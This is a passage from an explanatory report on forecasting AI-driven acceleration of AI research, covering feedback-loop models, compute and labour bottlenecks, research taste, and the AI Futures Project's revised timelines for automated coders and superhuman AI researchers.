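The jump could also be small because today's models acquire most of their deeper skills in training, and running more copies doesn't add to those skills. If research keeps requiring new skills, fast copies may soon run out of discoveries they can make and have to wait for a successor, which takes time to train even when AI does all the work.

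### The time around the loop

That wait is central to Ord's model. In the equation above, every improvement immediately enlarges the research workforce. In practice, the AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and build it into the next system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose that each trip takes six months and that the AI's measured ability is squared every time. Only 20 trips fit into ten years, and after 20 squarings the ability is enormous but still finite. If the trips instead take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and even adding the same fixed amount each time leads to infinity. Ord proves that divergence requires two conditions:

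- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The gains add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, no gain per trip around the loop can make up for it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An agent rewriting the software that surrounds its own model may take only seconds, but short loops like this each improve a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months, and new chip-making machinery takes decades.

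Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which new software adds to research labour only after a fixed delay. With any such delay, however short, the software cannot become infinitely good in finite time. It can still improve extremely fast. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every six months.

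A delay prevents progress from becoming infinite in finite time, but it doesn't change whether progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder, which in the basic model is λ/β, or r. Progress accelerates when this number is above 1, however long the delay. The delay does limit how fast an extra improvement can multiply, and more researchers or chips can't raise that limit unless they also shorten the development cycle.

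Ord's objection therefore affects the dates, but the r threshold still holds. In the most explosive case in the table, the first doubling takes seven months and the seventh takes three. If one pass through the loop also takes three months, then from about two and a half years onwards the equation includes labour from software that nobody is using yet. The equation's date of divergence, two years after that point, is therefore too early. After a tenfold jump the problem arises immediately, because the first doubling would take only three weeks.

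This objection applies less to the one-off speed-up. Automation enlarges the workforce in a single step, so the first years of rapid progress don't depend on the feedback loop repeating many times in quick succession.

Ord expects the growth rate to climb while AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall from human speed towards machine speed. Once generation times can fall no further, he expects progress to become a steady but much faster exponential, then level off as the software nears a ceiling. If research ended up ten times as fast, AI would make a decade of progress every year without any divergence.

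This also limits what anyone can infer from a short period of acceleration. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it could be on course to become infinite in a finite time, or to keep growing faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Ord suggests that frontier companies should report their generation times, which would show how much room for acceleration remains.

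### Is the loop strong enough now?

The basic model describes research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × response of research to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1.

They use their estimate of 1 for the first. For the last, Epoch AI's data imply that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

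They found almost no direct evidence on the remaining quantity, so they estimated it from staff surveys. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the uplift works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

At this rate, one doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by nearly half, which leads to 0.56 of a further doubling. To sustain itself, the loop would need each doubling to lead to at least one more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it hasn't reached that point, although they think it is getting stronger. In a METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

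The conclusion depends heavily on r and on how far one believes the staff. Keeping the other figures the same, the strength of the loop would be:

| Uplift since early 2025 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Twofold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.18 |

The loop exceeds the threshold only if both are at their highest estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and research output rises by less than the uplift in any case.

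But an average over 16 points could hide a much stronger effect at the end. By October 2026, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported had doubled within a few months. A doubling of research productivity would pass the threshold of 15% a point if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of the older one. If it were nine points ahead, the return would be 8% a point, about the same as the earlier average. These are again staff impressions, so they can't establish whether the effect became stronger.

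Company spending offers a check that doesn't rely on impressions. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much a little more AI labour would add to research. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with an estimate, based on 2023 data, that one extra index point is worth roughly 15% to 35% more copies of the AI. At 35%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for the loop to sustain itself, while at 15% even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes that share, and the 2023 data predate coding agents.

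Naam puts the loop further from the threshold, estimating that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, with r at 1, this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. That range includes 1.5, which Redwood Research considered more credible than the staff's fourfold figure. The two estimates of the loop's strength could therefore differ only because they assume different amounts of uplift.

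METR's assessment of Anthropic provides a rough test of both. A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress from other sources, such as new chips and staff. If each doubling leads to half of another doubling, that half leads to a quarter, and so on, until the total is twice the original. In general, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − s). METR's central estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would mean a strength of 0.4. Naam's range gives a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.25, close to the low end of what METR considers plausible. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 gives 2.3.

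The comparison is weak evidence for a loop stronger than Naam's. The formula describes where the pace settles, and a sudden improvement in AI tools could raise the pace above that level for a while. Anthropic may also have gained more than other companies. The doubling that METR measured could have happened without a self-sustaining loop.

Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously eventually, but with diminishing returns unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. He notes that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in its research shows no tasks that Claude completed with full autonomy. This supports his view of the present more than his forecast, because the feedback loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work. If r is 1.4, the feedback could be far too weak to sustain acceleration today but strong enough after full automation.

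A loop that crosses the threshold could also drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model development than with others, producing "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation in that process, training becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress has to come from the other one. Similarly, if a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help first with easily checked optimisation problems like these.

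## What could hold automated AI research back?

Automated research can keep accelerating only if nothing it depends on stays slow. Forecasters call an input or step a bottleneck if AI labour can't quickly replace it and it therefore limits the speed of the whole process. METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but some limits may appear only once AI does nearly all the work.

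### The slowest part

Suppose AI does 95% of the work on a research project instantly and the other 5% takes as long as before. The project then takes a twentieth of the time, so research speeds up at most 20 times. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI does the 95% ten times as fast instead of instantly, the project speeds up 6.9 times. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project speeds up 17 times, and better AI can add little after that. Halving the remaining 5% would raise the maximum speedup from 20 times to 40.

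| Share of work that becomes instant | Highest possible speed-up | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 20 | 18 days |
| 99% | 100 | Under 4 days |

Years of progress could therefore still happen in months if 5% of the work took human time, but not if 50% did. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the last 5% could be taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that takes human time. Companies might avoid a slow step by changing the whole process, as Indian drug makers did in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. But that took years of trial and regulatory work, and according to the essay, AI companies would probably need time for such changes too.

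The arithmetic also assumes that nobody new joins the slow part. If twice as many people work on it and can divide it between them, the limit doubles to 40. More people would not help if the slow part is waiting for an experiment to finish.

### Computing power for experiments

Experiments need chips, and in an explosion driven by software alone the number of chips hardly changes. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the interviews.

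Researchers can partly make up for scarce chips by thinking harder. They can choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale, or stop them as soon as the result is clear. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. Economists often build it into a production function with constant elasticity:

research output = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

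The weight w sets how much compute matters, and all three quantities start at 1. If σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and output has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. With compute fixed, that ceiling is

(1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If the elasticity σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. If σ is 1, output is compute^w × labour^(1 − w), which has no ceiling. The table shows how much research output grows when compute is fixed and the two weights are equal.

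| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Going from a few thousand researchers to the equivalent of 20 million would multiply labour several thousand times. At that stage, the difference between an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.8 matters a great deal, but the difference between 0.9 and 1 only becomes large later.

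The ceiling also depends on the weights. If a company spends its money efficiently, each input's initial weight is its share of spending. Whitfill, an economist at METR, cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those figures give compute a weight of 59%, which lowers the ceiling from 16 to about 8 at an elasticity of 0.8, and from 512 to about 120 at 0.9.

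Even without a ceiling, progress might not keep accelerating. For it to accelerate, the returns to research, r, have to exceed 1 if labour is the only input. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1 and the two have equal weights, a 1% increase in labour raises total research input by only about 0.5%, so r has to exceed 2. A summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, reports that giving compute about two-thirds of the weight cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

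### Two opposite estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from what AI companies buy. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If a company then uses twice as much compute per researcher, it still divides its budget between the two as before, and the elasticity is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, the elasticity is above 1, which means compute replaces labour easily.

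One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies' use of compute relative to labour rose more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If the two are weighted equally and compute is held fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research output about 330-fold, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration would again be r > 1.

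Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments that compute could run at close to the size of the latest model. They did this because a company that trains ever larger models may need ever larger experiments, since methods that work in a small model can fail in a big one. On this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

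The estimates differ because they use price trends that moved in opposite directions. A unit of computation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That growing share means they were using compute to replace other inputs if its price was falling, but that they probably couldn't do without it if its price was rising.

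The answer therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be, which the spending data can't settle. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, growth can become explosive only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates are fragile. They are based on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate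 fell to 0.89, below the threshold, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be more than 300.

The elasticity could also change during an explosion. Whitfill suggests that progress might accelerate while it is above 1 and die down once it falls below 1. Experiments inside companies could answer some of these questions. For example, Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* uses a different model, in which compute is fixed, but it has the same problem because nobody can yet measure the parameter it treats as probably the most important unknown.

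### The case that compute is a weak brake

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the fullest reply to the compute bottleneck argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics often assume that labour can replace compute in AI research about as easily as it replaces capital in the rest of the economy. One estimate of this elasticity of substitution, for American manufacturing, is 0.7. If labour and compute have equal weights, that value means that unlimited labour could speed up research only five or six times. The economic estimates Davidson reports range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply maximum speed-ups of roughly 2 to 100 times.

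He doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. The figures also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher too. Davidson cites a hypothesis by Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation used for automated research. Under this hypothesis, extra workers at first have to fit into a production process designed for fewer people, but companies eventually invent processes that make better use of them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems plausible for software and planning, but it might take months of experiments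 to show that a new process works.

Davidson's most direct objection is that experiments also come to need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But the frontier model also improves. Chan and colleagues point out that greater efficiency helps research and training in equal proportion, so it doesn't increase the number of experiments at frontier scale.

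Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for the missing experiments.

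Researchers may also need only one low-compute way to make progress, such as improving the software around a model, finding better training data, or learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models.

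Davidson judges, partly from conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. The ceiling is his judgement of how much unlimited talent could achieve with today's chips, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low one. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without more hardware. He expects compute to limit progress mainly in the later stages, after software has improved by several factors of ten.

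### How long training takes

A shortage of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and some steps take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every advance required training a new model from scratch, a company could complete about four generations a year.

That would not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. If software efficiency normally triples each year, it improves 1.3-fold in three months. Three years of progress in one year would require each of the four generations to be 2.3 times as efficient as the last, and ten years of progress would require each to be 16 times as efficient.

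Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats retraining time and fixed compute as the two major obstacles, but considers both surmountable. Companies could train from scratch less often by improving existing models with further training or better tools. They could also use efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method needs a quarter of the computation, a three-month run takes about three weeks.

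But the company can't use the whole gain for both speed and ability. It can reach the old level of ability after three weeks, train a better model in three months, or choose something in between. Useful training runs probably also have a minimum length, which is one reason Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking. Nobody has direct evidence of how far companies can shorten the cycle. Training time is therefore a stronger argument against ten years of progress in a few months than against three years of progress in one year.

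### Work that only people can do

Jones has also studied weak links, which are tasks that hold back a whole process because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for them. Cunningham and colleagues apply his work to AI research. If a company keeps adding chips to run AI agents while some steps still depend on the same number of people, each additional chip contributes less than the last.

The formula for the ceiling also applies here, with w as the share of work that only people can do. If that share is 5% and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, the ceiling is 20, as in Amdahl's law. Lower elasticities lower the ceiling further. At 0.3 it is 3.6, and near zero the whole process goes no faster than the human step.

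But the share of tasks that people have to do need not stay at 5%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can help when research consists of complementary tasks. More efficient AI does more work on the same chips, which brings research closer to the existing ceiling. More capable AI also reduces the human share of tasks, which raises the ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, reducing that share from 5% to 2.5% raises the ceiling as much as doubling the speed of every remaining human task.

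The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it can only show whether AI labour can replace human labour. It does show why a forecaster needs to know how fast the human share is shrinking as well as how large it is. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

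### Research taste

Deciding what to try is the step that researchers most often expect to remain human. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 of the 25 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is judging ideas, since a model can easily produce many. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ones.

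Taste is especially valuable when compute is scarce. If one in 20 of a company's experiments leads to an improvement, and better judgement raises this to one in five, the company makes four times as many discoveries with the same chips. An automated workforce with poor taste would therefore reach the compute bottleneck sooner, and one with excellent taste could partly overcome it. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. The group was very small, and the question covered all of a researcher's abilities, not just taste. Even so, more copies of a mediocre researcher might not provide the same gain.

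AI systems may acquire this skill too. Mythos Preview was better than earlier Claude models at suggesting a better next step where a researcher had gone wrong, and Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts, in some settings, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But choosing between ideas already written down is easier than finding a new research direction, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly at knowing when to change course.

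Most interviewees at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected it to require conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but their employers benefit from optimism. Field and colleagues conducted the interviews in August and September 2025, before the models that Anthropic's staff now say multiply their output. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the counts show which limits experts think of rather than how strong those limits are.

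### "Lossy" self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that several of these limits will keep AI from taking off even as it becomes central to its own development. He calls the process lossy because he expects more of the effort to be wasted as companies add agents and compute. He expects progress to look, in retrospect, closer to linear than exponential.

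Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at raising one score at a time, while building a leading model requires improving many abilities without damaging others. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance. A model that scores better on a test may also be no more useful. Lambert remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs and settings automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

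His second reason is that agents are hard to use in large numbers. A researcher who gets a lot done with three or four agents may struggle to find useful work for 30 or 40, and few people could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent mostly repeats what others have tried. This suggests that returns to additional labour will be low even if there are enough chips.

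Finally, people control the budgets, and Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of research compute to run experiments from start to finish. He also expects managers to keep arguing over which projects get compute. He considers this a fairly minor source of friction. Competition could also reduce it, since a company that trusted its AI systems with more compute might overtake one that didn't.

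Lambert's argument is compatible with the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic. He expected a year or more of rapid progress as companies used AI to clean up their whole development process, and thought AI might become able to replace most remote workers. But he doubts that this will lead to the discoveries needed for the next kind of AI, comparable to the arrival of reasoning models. Since he also predicts a short period of fast progress, observing one wouldn't help decide between his view and competing ones. His view would look much weaker if AI systems began to find such new approaches themselves, or if research kept accelerating after companies had made the obvious improvements.

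The supervision problem is also partly temporary. If AI systems learn to plan research and assign tasks, people won't have to think of 300 jobs a day. Lambert expects the AI managers to run into the same difficulty, but he doesn't say when. He doesn't estimate the overall loss either, so forecasters have a reason to expect slower progress but can't work out from his argument how much slower it would be.

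### Data

Training models requires data as well as computation. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also be unable to demonstrate tasks to AI systems that already do them better. Data came up as a limit in five of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and one frontier-company researcher said it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

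Reinforcement learning avoids the data shortage in mathematics, programming and parts of AI research, where a computer can check the answers and models can therefore learn from their own attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the same data. If that continues, better algorithms would relieve the shortage.

Data are more likely to limit which abilities an explosion would cover. In biology, checking a model's answer may mean waiting for a laboratory experiment, which may be expensive or give noisy results. AI could then become superhuman at improving software while its knowledge of living cells advanced much more slowly. That might still count as an intelligence explosion if measured by AI research, but superhuman ability at virtually all cognitive tasks would come later. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds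 that companies learn from how customers use their models. Such data accumulate only as fast as people adopt the products.

### Chips, power and money

An explosion driven by software needs no new chips once it has started, but chip supply affects how soon AI can automate research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has always depended on growing compute, and that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit how fast compute grows. They also describe a loop that would counter those limits, where more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips.

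AI companies have to commit money to compute before they know whether the revenue will come. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic couldn't buy $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 because it would go bankrupt if its revenue then grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and the compute that companies used for research and training both grew exponentially. In their model, compute contributes twice. Larger training runs produce better models directly, and more experiments lead to better algorithms. If compute grows more slowly, both contributions shrink, which gives

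future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14 months. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, as their model requires, but it flattened somewhat at the top. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only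 two families and the flattening suggests that extra compute may bring smaller gains at larger scales.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

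These delays depend on two assumptions. The first is that compute is the only important input to research on algorithms, which rules out a software explosion from the start. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model applies only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins. The second is the slow starting trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. If the horizon instead doubles every four months from 16 hours in April 2026, it reaches a month in May 2027, before the projected slowdown. The slowdown could still delay an 80% horizon of a working year, which the faster trend would reach only in early 2029.

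## What dates do current forecasts give, and what moves them?

The AI Futures Project combines trends, feedback and bottlenecks in one model, and has revised its dates four times since it published *AI 2027*. In November 2026 its forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Other forecasters give dates as late as 2050, though often for a different event.

### Dating AI by computing power

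In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an artificial general intelligence, and when companies would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she made five guesses at the amount needed and took a weighted average. One guess was that a system as smart as a person would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

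Her method combines chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold each year. At that rate, a system that needs a million times today's effective compute is 5.6 years away. If training compute and efficiency each double every year, it is ten years away.

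Tom Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023 added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten says that even 2043 now seems late, and that self-improvement has barely begun to have effects. If so, Cotra's dates can't have been too late mainly because her model left out this feedback.

### From coding skill to an automated coder

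The AI Futures Model also projects effective compute, but it estimates the required level from what AI systems can already do. Its first milestone is the automated coder. The original version estimated when it would arrive by extending the trend in time horizons, but forecasters disagree about how long a time horizon the milestone requires and about the shape of the trend.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the level. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn, then find the score that corresponds to that revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which covers only the work of software engineers. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and they give uplift the most weight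 because they are less unsure how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model takes the extra speed, uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

In August Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

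| Assumption | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift required is 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends much more on present uplift than on the requirement, and staff surveys measure present uplift badly. Kokotajlo's lower bound comes from a METR study. METR itself thought the study's figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

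A constant bias in the surveys would matter less for the doubling time. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25, then 4 seven months later. The extra speed therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the pace was slower.

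The full model includes feedback that the formula leaves out. As AI takes over more coding tasks, software improves faster and effective compute grows faster, so the doubling time shortens as AI gets closer to the automated coder milestone. METR reports that one of its researchers has also published a simplified version of the model for near-full automation of AI research.

### From an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher

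The model treats research taste separately from coding. Coding labour and research compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. In August, Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher's taste is worth four times the median researcher's. An AI system whose taste improved from the median to the top level would therefore multiply progress by about four without more chips.

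Each forecaster also estimates how quickly AI's taste improves as its general capability rises. Lifland raised his estimate because preliminary results from a forthcoming P-Zero Research evaluation put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. That performance may not carry over to open-ended research like that in the shadow evaluations.

The simulated automated coders become superhuman AI researchers once their research taste matches that of the best human researcher. How fast they then improve depends on the supply of compute and on how much harder it becomes to make new discoveries. Until August, the forecasting model assumed that a company could use every software improvement immediately. An update then added the time it takes to train a new AI system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

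The forecasters adjust the model's results before publishing them. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data, then speeds up the later stages because AI could also automate the design and production of chips. Halstead thinks the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 is too high, and lowers it to 60%. In a quarter of his simulations, he also requires at least six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, in case research contains slow steps that the model omits.

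### The critique of the first model

The model behind *AI 2027* was simpler. In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of it, which mainly criticized its steeper-than-exponential curve, where each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. Such a curve becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever horizon it starts from.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A time horizon that starts at one hour then reaches a working year after 41 months, and one that starts at one minute gets there after 50. The lower start adds a delay of only nine months, compared with almost three years if the doubling time were constant. Current ability therefore hardly affects the forecast, although the model seemed to rely on it. titotal also objected that the curve fitted the record of past horizons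 poorly.

The authors corrected some errors but defended the curve with the argument about projects of any length. That argument doesn't support a reduction of 10% in particular.

Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was December 2028, while his own was 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he writes that his later date now looks more accurate. The uplift method partly addresses titotal's objection, because the date it gives depends strongly on how much AI helps today and less on how steeply the curve bends.

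### What moved the dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the possible dates extend much further after it than before it. For example, 2027 could be the most likely single year, at 20%, even if there were a more than 50% chance that AGI would arrive after 2029.

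The new model of December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The next three revisions moved the dates earlier.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause |
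|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less speed-up before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | Small change, from uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

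In April Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR released its new task suite and the latest models stayed on the faster trend. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

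Assuming plain exponential growth, the change in the measured trend probably moved the forecast more than the revised threshold did. From an 80% horizon of one hour, a horizon of three working years is 12.6 doublings away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the date forward by roughly 19 months, and then lowering the threshold to one year brings it forward by about another six.

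In August, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the automated coder from all three methods. He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that they were moving at about 75% of its predicted pace, and got mid-2027. The agreement made him slightly more confident. Three months later, all the forecasters changed their dates substantially.

### The November forecast

METR's assessment implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates of when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

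| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
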